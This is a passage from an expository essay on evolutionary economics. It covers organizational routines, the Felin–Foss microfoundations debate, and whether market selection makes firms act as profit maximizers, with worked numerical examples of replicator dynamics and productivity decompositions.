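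Some owners had never heard of these practices, and others had heard of them but did not believe they would make a difference. This fits Nelson and Winter's picture of limited search. An economist who prefers to model firms as optimizers can reply that finding out was expensive, because the owners would otherwise have had to pay for the consultants.

Bloom and three colleagues returned nine years after the experiment began and reported the results in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still clearly ahead of the untreated ones. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread between firms. One would expect this pattern if copying is much easier for people who can visit the original. It fits less well with Nelson's report that better practices spread mainly through imitation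 between firms, although 17 weaving companies in one area are weak evidence compared with studies of whole industries.

Two of the main reasons for dropping a practice were that the manager who looked after it had left and that the directors had no time for it. Nine years of ordinary staff turnover were in effect a test of whether each practice could survive the replacement of one member. Many did not, and these seem to have depended on one person who insisted on them.

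Whether the practices that survived are routines depends on the definition. Weighing the yarn every morning and writing down the result is a repeated pattern of action, and if a storekeeper, a clerk and a supervisor all take part, it meets Feldman and Pentland's definition. It also meets Hodgson's if each of them reliably responds to the others. The survey scores are less direct evidence of routines. A 4 for performance tracking means that a manager described something an interviewer recognized as good tracking, and two plants can both earn a 4 by organizing the work in entirely different ways. The score is therefore closer to a measure of capability. The survey also grades firms against one list of approved practices, so it will miss an unusual local routine that works well, which is the kind of variation an evolutionary theorist wants to find.

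### Watching, counting and asking

The most direct way to study a routine is to watch it. Pentland (2010), in *The foundation is solid, if you know where to look*, defended ethnographic observation as the proper grounding for theories of routines. An ethnographer can see that a poster on the wall has no bearing on how the mechanics behave, or that a procedure survives because two departments have reached a truce over it. No other method is good at detecting such truces. But an observer who spends two years in one organization cannot tell whether its routine has changed a lot or a little compared with the differences between organizations, and the theory depends on that comparison.

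A second approach is to write down each performance as a string of actions and compare the strings. In *Organizational Routines as Grammars of Action* (1994), Pentland and Henry Rueter did this for calls to a software company's support desk. The calls could all differ, but the staff combined a limited set of moves in regular ways, much as speakers combine words. Researchers commonly measure the difference between two strings by counting the single steps they must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. By this measure, the five-move and six-move solutions in Egidi's deal are four edits apart. The count doesn't show that the pairs had divided the work differently, and two players following identical rules on different deals could easily produce strings just as far apart.

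Coding actions by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use the traces that people leave in software. A clinic's electronic health records, for instance, store the time of each entry and the role of the person who made it. Pentland and others have used such records to track how the sequence of steps in a visit changes over months and across thousands of patients, which no observer could do. The records leave out whatever happens away from the computer, such as a nurse talking to the doctor in the corridor. They can also make work look more routine than it is. If the software won't open the second form until someone has completed the first, every visit will show the same order, whatever the staff would otherwise have done.

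Surveys cover far more firms than any of these methods and connect practices to profits, but they rely on what managers say. They are useful for establishing that firms differ and that the differences matter, but they reveal little about what people copied from whom.

A franchise chain whose outlets all run the same software could supply much of the missing data. It would have records of the same work in the original outlet and in hundreds of copies, the dates staff joined and left, and each outlet's profits. A researcher could use these records to estimate something like the heritability (h²) of a particular routine, and to check whether an outlet still worked the same way after the people trained by headquarters had left.

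## The objection that routines must be explained by individuals

If an outlet began to work differently after particular people left, its results probably depended more on them than on a routine. The management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss think this may be true of much of what researchers call routines. In *Organizational Routines* (2004), they argued that evolutionary economists use routines to explain what firms do, but that the routines themselves need an explanation, which has to begin with individuals.

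### Who works there

Felin and Foss argued that explanations based on routines are incomplete and may hide the real causes. They start from methodological individualism, the view that social scientists must ultimately explain what groups do by what individuals do, want and believe. They claim that Nelson and Winter and their followers treat a routine as something that belongs to the organization and has effects of its own, without working out how it arises from the actions of the people involved.

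The causes Felin and Foss had in mind mostly concern who founds, joins and leaves a firm. Talented scientists choose to work in the best laboratories, so a laboratory's record may reflect who applied more than how it organizes research. Felin and Foss compared this to research on schools. Sociologists first attributed differences in how much pupils learned to their schools, but later found that differences between the pupils mattered far more. The same doubt applies to the successful carmakers that former Olds employees founded.

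Levitt and March had described routines as independent of the individuals who carry them out. Felin and Foss replied that whether a routine survives departures depends on who leaves. They pointed to evidence that firms can acquire a capability by hiring a few key people, which suggests that the capability belonged to those people.

They also thought that Nelson and Winter had departed from the Carnegie School, whose standard operating procedures were mostly explicit rules that somebody had designed. They objected that Nelson and Winter's comparison between routines and individual skill is only a metaphor and does not explain how the skills of several people combine.

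Another objection is to the usual explanation that routines come from experience. A firm cannot have learned by repetition what it did the first time. In *The Endogenous Origins of Experience, Routines and Organizational Capabilities*, Felin and Foss (2011) traced this explanation to behaviorism, which explained behavior by outside stimuli. They borrowed the "poverty of stimulus" argument that linguists use to claim that children know more grammar than they could have learned from the speech they hear. In the same way, two founders with similar careers may build very different firms because they bring different ideas to what they have seen. *Experience and repetition as antecedents of organizational routines and capabilities* (Felin, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, listed people's intentions and new knowledge among the problems for accounts based on experience.

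Finally, Felin and Foss argued that the concept of a routine is too loose to test. Scholars had used it to cover so much, including memory, strategy and incentives, that a firm's routines became hard to distinguish from the firm. Researchers could then pick a successful company and identify its capabilities afterward, without making a prediction that could fail.

### Coleman's diagram in a bottle factory

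Felin and Foss, with the sociologist Peter Abell, restated the argument using a diagram that the American sociologist James Coleman popularized. The diagram has two points at the top for facts about a group and two at the bottom for individuals, and is called "Coleman's boat" or "Coleman's bathtub" because of its shape.

Suppose a bottle factory has a routine for cracked bottles: whoever finds one tells the furnace crew before the end of the shift. The factory spoils 20 crates per thousand, while a rival without the routine spoils 30. The diagram has four arrows:

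- **From the firm to the individual.** Because of the routine, a packer who finds a crack knows whom to tell and expects them to listen.
- **From the individual's situation to the individual's action.** Since reporting seems worth the trouble, the packer reports the crack. A furnace operator, who is expected to respond, adjusts the temperature.
- **From individuals back to the firm.** Over hundreds of shifts, these adjustments add up to fewer spoiled crates.
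- **Straight across the top.** The reporting routine lowers spoilage.

Abell, Felin and Foss (2007), in *Building Micro-foundations for the Routines, Capabilities, and Performance Links*, argued that no real mechanism corresponds to the top arrow alone. Researchers may use that arrow to record a correlation, or as shorthand when they already understand the steps beneath it. Otherwise they cannot rule out other explanations, such as the possibility that the factory attracts careful packers who would have reported cracks without any routine.

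Abell and colleagues also built a model to show what the missing steps might look like. Leaving out chance, worker i produces

Yᵢ = b₀ × (Xᵢ × Σ aᵢₖXₖ)^b₁

where X is a worker's skill and effort, aᵢₖ is the effect of colleague k on worker i's output, the sum runs over all of i's colleagues, and b₀ and b₁ are constants for the routine. Workers bear the cost of their own effort while colleagues get part of the benefit, so everyone does too little. Managers cannot observe all these effects, but they can estimate the average and introduce a routine based on it.

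A simplified example shows why such a routine helps without being optimal. Suppose taking extra care costs a worker $10 a day in effort and earns that worker $6. Half the workers are at the furnace, where each worker's extra care also saves colleagues $16, and half label bottles, where it saves colleagues nothing. Left to themselves, none of them takes extra care. A manager who knows only that extra care saves colleagues $8 on average asks everyone to take it, and the gain is $4 per worker. If only the furnace workers took extra care, the gain would be $12 for each of them, or $6 per worker across the factory.

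Abell and colleagues tried to explain routines at the level of individuals. Their model explains how a routine could raise output, but not where the routine came from. No individual in the model creates the routine, because they introduced it by what they called "dictatorial fiat," which they acknowledged was a significant limitation.

### The replies

Foss (2012), in *Micro-foundations All Over the Place*, recalled that evolutionary economists met the criticism with "considerable hostility". He also recalled a 2008 conference panel in Copenhagen at which he and Abell faced Winter and Thorbjørn Knudsen.

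Hodgson (2011), in *The Mirage of Microfoundations*, attacked methodological individualism itself. The term can mean explaining social phenomena by individuals alone, or by individuals and the relations between them. Hodgson argued that nobody has ever explained social phenomena by individuals alone. In the bottle factory, the packer's report has an effect only because the person who hears it runs the furnace and is expected to respond. Hodgson accepted explanations that include these relations, but thought "individualism" was a misleading name for such explanations. He also asked why explanations should stop at individuals, since one could use the same reasoning to demand explanations in terms of brain cells and atoms.

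Hodgson used an example from economics to warn against relying on explanations based on individuals. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that even if every consumer makes the best possible choices, total demand in a market can respond to prices in almost any way. Economists could therefore infer little about the market as a whole from the rationality of individuals.

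In *Problems at the Foundation?*, Winter (2011) objected mainly to how Felin and Foss had read the literature. He granted that they had made valuable points but found it implausible that behaviorists such as B. F. Skinner had strongly shaped research on routines. He also complained that Felin and Foss had ignored work that contradicted their reading. Winter seems right about behaviorism, since a manager who satisfices compares results with a standard and looks for alternatives, which is much more than responding to a stimulus.

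Nelson and Winter also devoted a chapter of their 1982 book to individual skill. Felin and Foss knew this, but were asking how the skills of many people fit together. Nelson and Winter's better answer is that workers respond to each other's signals and observe a truce. This explains how a routine keeps going much better than it explains how people arrived at the signals and the truce.

Pentland rejected the charge that the concept has no empirical footing. He replied that ethnographers had been watching people carry out routines for years, and that their findings directly contradicted Felin and Foss's main claims. Feldman's study of university housing, for example, traced changes in routines to the staff's goals. In 2004 Felin and Foss had seen the large number of ethnographic studies as a sign that the concept was imprecise. In 2012 they and two coauthors cited some of the same research,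 including Pentland and Rueter's study of support calls, as evidence about the individuals and processes behind routines, which largely concedes Pentland's point. But observing people in one firm cannot show how much of its advantage over another firm comes from whom it hired.

Hodgson and Knudsen (2011), in *Poverty of stimulus and absence of cause*, responded to the argument about experience. They had written that habits depend crucially on stimuli from the social environment, which they said makes the environment necessary but not sufficient, so they readily agreed that personality and genes matter too. They also asked whether Felin and Foss, who had written of free will and causal "wiggle room," believed that human intentions have no cause. If intentions do have causes, an explanation that stops at a founder's decision is as incomplete as one that stops at a routine.

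### Causes and parts

The diagram has its own difficulty, which Foss described in *Relations Between Micro and Macro Levels* (2009). If a routine exists only because of what people do, it is hard to see how it can also influence what they do.

The Dutch philosopher Jack Vromen based his reply on this. A conductor's signal causes a choir's members to start singing, but their singing makes up the performance rather than causing it. Vromen (2010), in *MICRO-Foundations in Strategic Management*, argued that Abell, Felin and Foss had confused these two relations. The packers' reports and the furnace crew's adjustments make up the reporting routine, so they cannot also be a missing link between the routine and lower spoilage. Vromen redrew the diagram as a square, with causes running from left to right on both levels and vertical lines connecting each thing at the top to its parts. "The routine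 lowered spoilage" then describes the process in less detail without leaving out a cause.

Foss (2010) summarized the answer in *The Vromen/Abell-Felin-Foss Debate*, where he and his coauthors maintained that causes can run between levels and that no mechanism operates at the level of the firm alone. They allowed that routines might be causes at that level under some definitions. If a routine is a set of instructions, called a nominal routine, a franchise chain can write it before hiring anyone, and it can then influence what the crew does. But if a routine is a pattern of action, it does not exist before people act, and Vromen's objection stands.

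Felin and Foss (2011) answered Winter, Pentland, Hodgson and Knudsen in *The (proper) microfoundations of routines and capabilities*. They argued that the replies had reinforced several of their own points, and they again raised the lack of a clear concept of routines. They also proposed a "rationalist alternative" that gives more weight to people's own reasoning and choices.

### Two different demands

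These replies seriously weaken the philosophical demand that individuals come first in any explanation. An explanation can meet that demand only if it is allowed to include relations between people, and then an explanation based on routines can meet it too, since a routine largely consists of such relations. In 2004 Felin and Foss themselves defended only a weak form of individualism, in which routines can have a secondary influence on individuals.

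A result from game theory counts against tracing every difference between firms to their staff. Groups of similar players can settle into different patterns of behavior in the same game. In one factory, packers might stop reporting cracks because they expect the furnace crew to ignore them, and the crew, getting no reports, never learns to respond. In another factory with equally able people, everyone expects reports to be useful, so the packers make them and the crew acts on them. The two factories could spoil different numbers of crates for years even if they had hired the same kinds of people.

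Anyone who explains a firm's behavior by its routines still has to say who does what, why the others go along, and what would happen if particular people left. Whether a growing firm can copy its own success depends partly on the answers. If a routine keeps spoilage low at its factory, the firm can try to teach that routine to a second crew. But if the low spoilage depends on one exceptional furnace operator, a second plant may be no better than average.

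How much depends on the staff is therefore an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between industries. The trial at Indian weaving firms partly supports both sides. Bloom and his colleagues chose the plants at random, so self-selection by talented workers is a poor explanation for the gains, but some of the practices lapsed when the managers who looked after them left.

Two of the other complaints are also justified. Winter himself had said that the origin of routines "deserves vastly more attention", and Nelson and Winter had admitted to using the word flexibly. But the complaints matter more in strategic management, the field Felin and Foss were mainly addressing, because it tries to explain why one company outperforms another. Abell and colleagues noted that Nelson and Winter wanted to explain industries and whole economies, and used routines to do so. An account of an industry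 often doesn't have to explain why a particular firm is good at its work, as long as the firm's advantage lasts and can spread.

### After the dispute

Felin, Foss and colleagues (2012), in *Microfoundations of Routines and Capabilities*, set out a more accommodating research program. They divided the microfoundations of routines into individuals, social processes, and organizational structure and design, and accepted that collective concepts may remain part of an explanation. They also defined microfoundations as causes one level below what they explain. By this definition, firms can provide the microfoundations of an industry, as they do in Nelson and Winter's models.

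The journal issue that accompanied this program included work on groups whose members know who knows what, on the role of individual entrepreneurs, and on habit. In *Habit, Deliberation and Action*, Winter still objected to the critics' philosophical premises and their neglect of empirical research. But he acknowledged a "valid core concern" about human nature and how individuals relate to organizations, and he looked for a foundation in a psychology that includes habit as well as deliberation.

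Scholars still disagree about Coleman's diagram. *Setting The Record Straight*, an undated project description, reports a growing literature that rejects it as a framework for management theory. It argues that the diagram is more flexible than these critics allow, and that they wrongly take it to imply strong views about human agency and what the social world is made of. Felin has continued to emphasize reasoning over experience, including in 2025 papers on theory-driven experimentation and on how entrepreneurs reason about causes. Few researchers would now deny that individuals belong in the study of routines, but the field has not agreed on whether explanations must start with them. Researchers also seem to have done more to list the components of routines than to measure how much each contributes to the differences between firms.

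## Whether market selection makes firms act as profit maximizers

Many economists would say that one can predict markets without knowing how firms work inside. If competition eliminates the firms that fail to maximize profit, one can treat the survivors as maximizers, whatever their routines or staff. Winter doubted this "as-if" argument, but his own theory also relies on selection, so he could not object to selection itself and had to ask what outcome it leads to.

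### Alchian's travelers and Friedman's leaves

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the problem that nobody can simply choose the most profitable action when the future is uncertain. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap, so the action that looked best may turn out worse than another. Alchian therefore looked at what happens to firms instead of what they intend. Whatever their reasoning, firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses.

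In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be traveling later, although none of them chose the road for its gas stations. If the gas stations move to another road, the remaining travelers will be on that road, even though no one has changed route. An industry may respond to higher wages in the same way. Every businessman may truthfully report that he has not adjusted his workforce, but the firms that already use less labor per machine now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the industry's average ratio of labor to capital falls.

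In Alchian's account, firms need only positive profits to survive, not maximum profits. A firm has to be better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Luck also matters. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when the players are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's long life is therefore weak evidence of its skill unless one knows how many companies started at the same time.

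According to Tokumaru in *Innovation and Organization*, other economists strengthened this argument. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that, in the long run, active competition leaves only firms that have almost or completely optimized. In 1953 Friedman concluded that, under a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and chose the most profitable course. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, because one can predict where leaves will be dense by supposing that each leaf seeks the most sunlight, even though leaves do not seek anything.

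Alchian was predicting the direction in which an industry moves when conditions change, while Friedman was also making a claim about where it ends up. Alchian had warned that economists might be pushing their luck if they assumed that firms would converge on the best possible action. Friedman's argument from selection needs five premises:

1. Some firms behave as profit maximizers would, whether by calculation, habit or chance.
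2. These firms earn more than the others.
3. Firms that earn more grow, and the others shrink.
4. Firms keep behaving in the same way while this happens.
5. Conditions stay stable for long enough.

The surviving firms then act as if they maximized profit. Friedman also pointed to economists' long record of successful predictions, but many of those predictions, including the one about the missing hundred-dollar bills, would also fit a theory that doesn't assume maximization.

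### The arithmetic of selection

The biologist and statistician R. A. Fisher laid the mathematical basis for this kind of argument in 1930. As Silverberg and Verspagen (1995) explain in *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth*, most evolutionary models in economics use some version of his approach. Its core is the replicator equation, a rule by which a type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the population average. Let xᵢ be firm i's share of the market, fᵢ its fitness (here its rate of profit), and f̄ the average fitness, weighted by shares. In each period,

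change in xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Suppose two bottle makers start with half the market each. One earns 20 percent on its capital and the other breaks even, so the average profit rate is 10 percent. The more profitable firm's share rises by 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.05, to 55 percent, which raises the average to 11 percent. In the next period its share rises by 0.55 × (0.20 − 0.11) = 0.0495, to just under 60 percent, and the average rises to 11.99 percent.

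Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, in the form economists use, gives the speed of this improvement. Average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness, which is the weighted average of the squared distances from the mean. In the first period both firms are 0.10 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.01, which equals the rise from 10 to 11 percent. In the second period the variance is 0.55 × 0.09² + 0.45 × 0.11² = 0.0099, which again equals the rise. The variance shrinks as the better firm gains market share, so the average hardly changes once that firm has nearly the whole market.

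The theorem only partly supports Friedman, because the winner is just the best of the firms present. If both bottle makers use poor techniques, the one with the better technique still takes over. *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models* (Windrum 2004) notes that the replicator equation has no source of new variety, so modelers add random innovation to it. They often slow selection as well, because real customers do not know about every product and an industry that eliminates its weaker firms quickly has fewer firms left to discover something better.

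### When profit depends on the competition

Fisher's theorem also assumes that each firm's fitness is constant. In most markets it isn't, because a firm's profit depends on how much its competitors produce. The economist Mark Schaffer showed in 1989 that selection can then work against profit maximization.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If one raises its output to 6, the price falls to 2, and it earns 12 while its rival earns 8. Its profit has fallen by a quarter, but it now earns more than its rival, so it will gain market share if both firms reinvest their profits.

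If the rival also moves to 6, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything. A firm that then went back to 4 would earn 8, but it would fall behind its rival, which would earn 12. Average profit fell from 16 to 10 to zero, although each move put a firm ahead or let it catch up. Under Fisher's theorem, average profit could only have risen.

This matters only if relative profit decides who succeeds, for example because firms grow by reinvesting their earnings or copy whichever firm is doing best. If firms only need to cover their costs, both can keep producing 4 indefinitely. The effect also nearly disappears when there are many firms, because a small firm can hardly hurt its rivals by lowering the market price. With 99 firms in the same market, each would produce 0.120 to maximize its own profit and about 0.121 to avoid falling behind its rivals.

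Profit can also rise with the number of firms that use the same technique. Suppose bottle factories choose between two machines, and parts and mechanics are easier to find for the more common one. Factories with a Miller machine earn 30 percent times Miller's share of the industry, and those with a Novak earn 20 percent times Novak's share. If Miller starts with 30 percent of the factories, its users earn 9 percent and Novak's earn 14 percent, so Miller machines disappear from the industry. The industry ends up earning 20 percent with only Novaks, although it would have earned 30 percent with only Millers. Windrum cited models by Brian Arthur, Paul David and others in which markets settle on inferior technologies for similar reasons.

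*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley 2002) models a whole economy in which firms buy their inputs out of retained earnings and prices respond to what they produce. The results support part of Friedman's argument. If two firms have the same technology and equally patient owners, a maximizer drives out a firm that repeatedly does strictly worse. But the economy as a whole could still end up with an inefficient mix of firms.

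In one of their examples, four firms turn the same input into two goods that consumers want in nearly fixed proportions, which one can think of as bottles and caps. A bottle specialist makes 1 bottle and 0.1 caps from each unit of input, and a cap specialist makes 0.05 bottles and 1 cap. The other two firms are mixed producers. The first makes 0.9 bottles and 0.15 caps per unit, and the second makes 0.3 bottles and 0.7 caps. The specialists are more efficient as a pair. If the bottle specialist gets 94 percent of the input and the cap specialist gets 6 percent, together they make more of both goods than the first mixed producer could with all of it.

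But nothing keeps the specialists in the right proportion. When the bottle specialist grows too large, the price of bottles collapses and it takes a heavy loss. The cap specialist makes a large profit and then overproduces too. The mixed producers suffer less from these swings. When consumers are insistent enough about the proportion of bottles to caps, the mixed producers drive both specialists out of the market, even if all four firms do the best they can with their own technology. A newcomer with the bottle specialist's technology can then lose all its capital, even if it starts with a third of the industry's total. If the two specialists merged, however, they could divide the input properly and would drive out the mixed producers.

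### Rules that only look right

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, criticized Alchian in 1952 for combining selection with random behavior. According to Tokumaru, she argued that firms without motives would not compete, so nothing would eliminate the badly adapted ones. She also objected that firms try to change their environment rather than simply accept it. To predict which firms will survive a change, economists would need to know all the reactions it sets off, and they know very little about these.

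Selection also cannot spread a technique that firms choose at random. If a factory tossed a coin every month to choose between techniques A and B, it might earn a good profit with B, buy more machines, and then use A on all of them. Its growth would not spread B. In the breeder's formula, the heritability would be zero. Winter concluded in his 1964 dissertation that an argument from selection needs something that persists in each firm, and he found it in the firm's rules of action, later called routines.

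This created a new difficulty for Friedman, because profits depend on what a firm does, not on the rule it used to decide. Suppose one bottle factory always works out which technique is cheaper, and another always uses B out of habit. At a wage of $100, both use B and spend $1,200 to make 100 crates. If competition has pushed the price of 100 crates down to $1,200, both break even, and neither grows or shrinks. In this state, which Winter called a selection equilibrium, a firm that maximizes and a firm that follows a fixed habit can coexist indefinitely.

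The two factories behave differently only when conditions change. If the wage falls to $60, the first factory switches to A and spends $900, while the second still uses B and spends $960. The second factory will disappear if wages stay low for long enough, but not if they soon rise again. Even if wages stay low, the habit may persist in the industry if new factories that share it keep entering.

In the sixth chapter of their 1982 book, Nelson and Winter analyzed the selection equilibrium of an industry whose losing firms also search for better techniques. The outcome can look just like the textbook equilibrium, with the price equal to the lowest possible unit cost, if some firm finds the cheapest technique and firms can grow without their unit costs rising. Nelson and Winter also warned that the ranking of rules by profit may change with market conditions, which is the problem in Blume and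 Easley's example.

The requirement that some firm finds the cheapest technique is harder to meet when firms satisfice. If the wage is $100, every factory uses A, and the price just covers the cost of $1,300, the firms may all be satisfied, and then none of them looks for B. In 1971 Winter proved a theorem on when an industry of satisficing firms still reaches the textbook outcome. The theorem relies on a few firms, which he called the innovating remnant, that keep trying new things while the others are satisfied. The as-if argument therefore depends partly on firms whose behavior static theory does not describe.

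### Profit and survival

Profitable firms grow only if their owners leave money in the business. In Blume and Easley's model, owners who care more about the future reinvest more, and the extra reinvestment can outweigh bad decisions. Suppose a maximizing firm turns each dollar into $1.10 a year and its owner reinvests 90 percent of that, while a worse-run firm turns each dollar into $1.05 and its owner reinvests 96 percent. The maximizer's capital shrinks by 1 percent a year, and the other firm's grows by 0.8 percent.

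Uncertainty increases the conflict between maximizing profit and surviving. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that the policy with the highest expected profit, meaning the expected value of the owner's dividends, does not give a firm its best chance of survival. An owner who prefers money now to money later will keep only a limited reserve in the firm and take out the rest, and a run of losses will eventually exhaust that reserve.

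For example, suppose a firm has a 60 percent chance each month of gaining $100 and otherwise loses $100, and that its owner does best by keeping a reserve of $500 and taking out anything above that. Five bad months in a row will always bankrupt this firm, so it lasts less than 14 years on average. A firm that starts with the same $500 and never pays its owner anything has about an 87 percent chance of never going bankrupt. After a few centuries, nearly all the surviving original firms would be ones that never paid their owners, even though that policy was worse for the owners. The other owners' money isn't necessarily gone, since they could have used their dividends to start new firms. But an economist who inferred the most profitable policy from the oldest firms would get it wrong.

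A simulation by the German economist Ulrich Witt, which Tokumaru describes, had a similar result for a different reason. Firms that maximized profit earned the most but survived less well than firms following adaptive rules. The maximizers operated at almost exactly the best scale for current demand, so they had little margin when demand changed unexpectedly.

People may also favor survival before any market has selected for it. In the experiment in Oprea's *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (2014), participants decided when to withdraw earnings from a randomly changing cash reserve, knowing they could go bankrupt. When the most profitable policy also gave them a good chance of survival, they moved decisively toward it. When profit and survival were sharply opposed, they persistently kept too much cash in reserve. In the paper's supplement, Oprea showed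 that ordinary risk aversion could not explain this, because hoarding made participants' earnings more variable than the best policy would have. The experiment supports the idea that pursuing profit and pursuing survival can lead to different behavior. It also means that caution among firms is not by itself evidence of selection, since their managers may have been cautious from the beginning.

Blume and Easley found that if all investors have correct expectations, they solve these problems by moving money to the best firms. But badly run firms then never get any money, so selection plays no role. If investors disagree, the result depends on whether those who are wrong lose wealth.

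Alvaro Sandroni, and later Blume and Easley, proved that markets shift wealth toward investors with accurate beliefs under strong conditions. Investors must be equally patient and able to trade claims on every possible future event. Each investor then sells claims on events they consider nearly impossible and buys claims on events they expect. Over time, those with wrong beliefs lose wealth because they have sold the claims that pay off. This can fail when many events can't be traded on. For example, optimists may push the price of an asset so high that better-informed investors sensibly spend more now and save less. The optimists' share of the wealth can then grow, making more money available to the badly run firms they believe in.

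### Responding to prices without maximizing

In the seventh chapter of their 1982 book, Nelson and Winter derived one of economists' most useful predictions, that higher wages lead firms to use less labor, from a model in which firms do not maximize profit. They divided an industry's response to a price change into three effects.

Some firms have rules that already respond to prices, such as a standing instruction to use the second machine when overtime becomes expensive. Nelson and Winter described this as movement along a rule. The selection effect, an idea from Alchian, changes an industry's average because some firms grow relative to others. Suppose half the industry's output comes from factories using technique A, which needs 10 workers per 100 crates, and half from factories using technique B, which needs 6. The average is 8 workers per 100 crates. If higher wages help the factories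 using B expand to three-quarters of the output, the average falls to 7, although no factory has changed its technique.

The search effect is less obvious, because it works even if firms come across new techniques entirely at random. Suppose a factory using A tries out whatever it finds and adopts it only if it is cheaper at current prices. One option needs 12 workers and one machine, and another needs 8 workers and three machines. With machines at $150 a day, the costs are:

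| Technique | Cost at a wage of $60 | Cost at a wage of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10 workers, 2 machines | $900 | $1,300 |
| 12 workers, 1 machine | $870 | $1,350 |
| 8 workers, 3 machines | $930 | $1,250 |

At the low wage, the factory accepts the option that uses more labor and rejects the one that uses less. At the high wage, it does the opposite. The wage affects which techniques the factory keeps but not which ones it finds, so over many such trials a high wage moves the industry toward techniques that use less labor.

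The result predicts that labor use will fall, but not how far or how fast, and the fall may not be visible. If factories using A are better run in other ways, they may keep growing after the wage goes up, only more slowly than they would have otherwise. The response also depends on which techniques are available. If firms in an industry know of no technique that uses less labor than A, they can raise their prices or shrink, but they cannot economize on labor until someone discovers one.

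### Where the as-if argument holds

Winter thought a good theory of the firm should explain when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption. It is most reasonable in an old industry with many small firms and slowly changing technology, where some firms have already found the best methods and the others have had time to copy them or fail. Firms also have to reinvest much of what they earn or have well-informed investors. They need enough reserves to survive bad luck. Prices must settle as firms grow and shrink, and a technique's advantage must not depend on how many other firms use it.

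The assumptions an economist needs depend on the prediction. To predict that higher wages will tend to reduce the use of labor, it is enough to assume that firms differ or search for new techniques, that they stick for a while with what works, and that costs influence which firms grow or which techniques they adopt. Predicting exactly how much labor the industry will use requires nearly all of the stronger conditions.

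The result also depends on which wages the industry has already faced. Suppose wages have moved between $60 and $100 many times, and each level has lasted long enough to drive out factories with the wrong technique. The remaining factories probably have rules that work at both wages, and an economist can treat them as maximizers when the wage next moves within that range. But if the wage jumps to $200 for the first time, competition will not yet have removed the factories whose rules fail at that level. Maximizing and habitual factories may both have used technique B for years, so their past profits would not show which will adjust.

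## How strongly markets select among firms

How long competition takes to remove factories that are badly adapted to a new wage depends on how quickly better firms gain market share from worse ones. If a wage lasts ten years, nearly all the badly adapted factories will close in that time if better firms gain a tenth of the market every year, but most will still be running when the wage next changes if that gain takes thirty years. Economists can estimate this speed from yearly records held by statistical offices and commercial databases for many thousands of firms.

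### Within and between components

An industry's average productivity can rise because its firms improve or because its better firms grow. Let sᵢ be firm i's market share and πᵢ its productivity, so that the industry's average is the sum of sᵢ × πᵢ. Write Δ for a change from one year to the next and a bar for the average of the two years. Then

change in the average = Σ s̄ᵢ × Δπᵢ + Σ Δsᵢ × π̄ᵢ

The sum containing Δπᵢ is the within component, the part due to change inside firms. The sum containing Δsᵢ is the between component, the part due to shifts in share.

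Suppose two bottle makers each have half the market, with productivity of 1 and 2. A year later their shares are 0.4 and 0.6, and their productivity is 1.1 and 2.1. Average productivity, weighted by market share, has risen by 0.20, from 1.5 to 1.7. The within component is 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.10, and the between component is −0.1 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 2.05 = 0.10.

Biologists make a similar split with an equation that George Price published in 1970. Let wᵢ be a firm's new share divided by its old one, and weight all averages by the old shares. Then

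change in the average = Cov(wᵢ, πᵢ) + E(wᵢ × Δπᵢ)

The covariance is positive if the firms that started out more productive gained share. E(wᵢ × Δπᵢ) is the average change inside firms. For the two bottle makers, the values of w are 0.8 and 1.2, and each part again comes to 0.10. Fisher's theorem is the special case in which the trait is fitness itself and no firm changes, so only the covariance of fitness with itself remains, which is its variance. *Mechanisms of Schumpeterian competition* reinterprets economists' productivity accounts as uses of Price's equation.

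Both equations are accounting identities, so they hold for any numbers, whether they describe firms, bacteria or AI models. A between component of 0.10 means that the better bottle maker grew, but the cause may have been something other than its being better, such as a fire at its rival's warehouse.

Firms that open or close need separate terms, since they have no productivity in one of the two years. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025), a study of Indonesian firms, sets out a formula by Marc Melitz and Sašo Polanec that adds two terms to the change among survivors:

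- **Entry:** entrants' share × (entrants' average − survivors' new average)
- **Exit:** exiters' old share × (survivors' old average − exiters' average)

Suppose the two bottle makers are the survivors. Other firms, which had 20 percent of the old market and a productivity of 1, have closed, and newcomers with a productivity of 1.5 have taken 10 percent of the new market. Exit adds 0.2 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.10, and entry contributes 0.1 × (1.5 − 1.7) = −0.02. The industry's average productivity rises by 0.28, from 1.40 to 1.68.

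### Large and lasting gaps

Markets can select among firms only if firms differ, and their productivity differs widely. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) reports that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. Hsieh and Klenow found average ratios above 5 in China and India, and Fox and Smeets found an average of 3.27 across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries.

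These figures refer to total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor, capital and materials together. Syverson stressed that it is a residual, so it includes everything the researcher failed to measure. Better management practices probably account for some of the gap, but more skilled workers or newer machines that the accounts record badly may also contribute.

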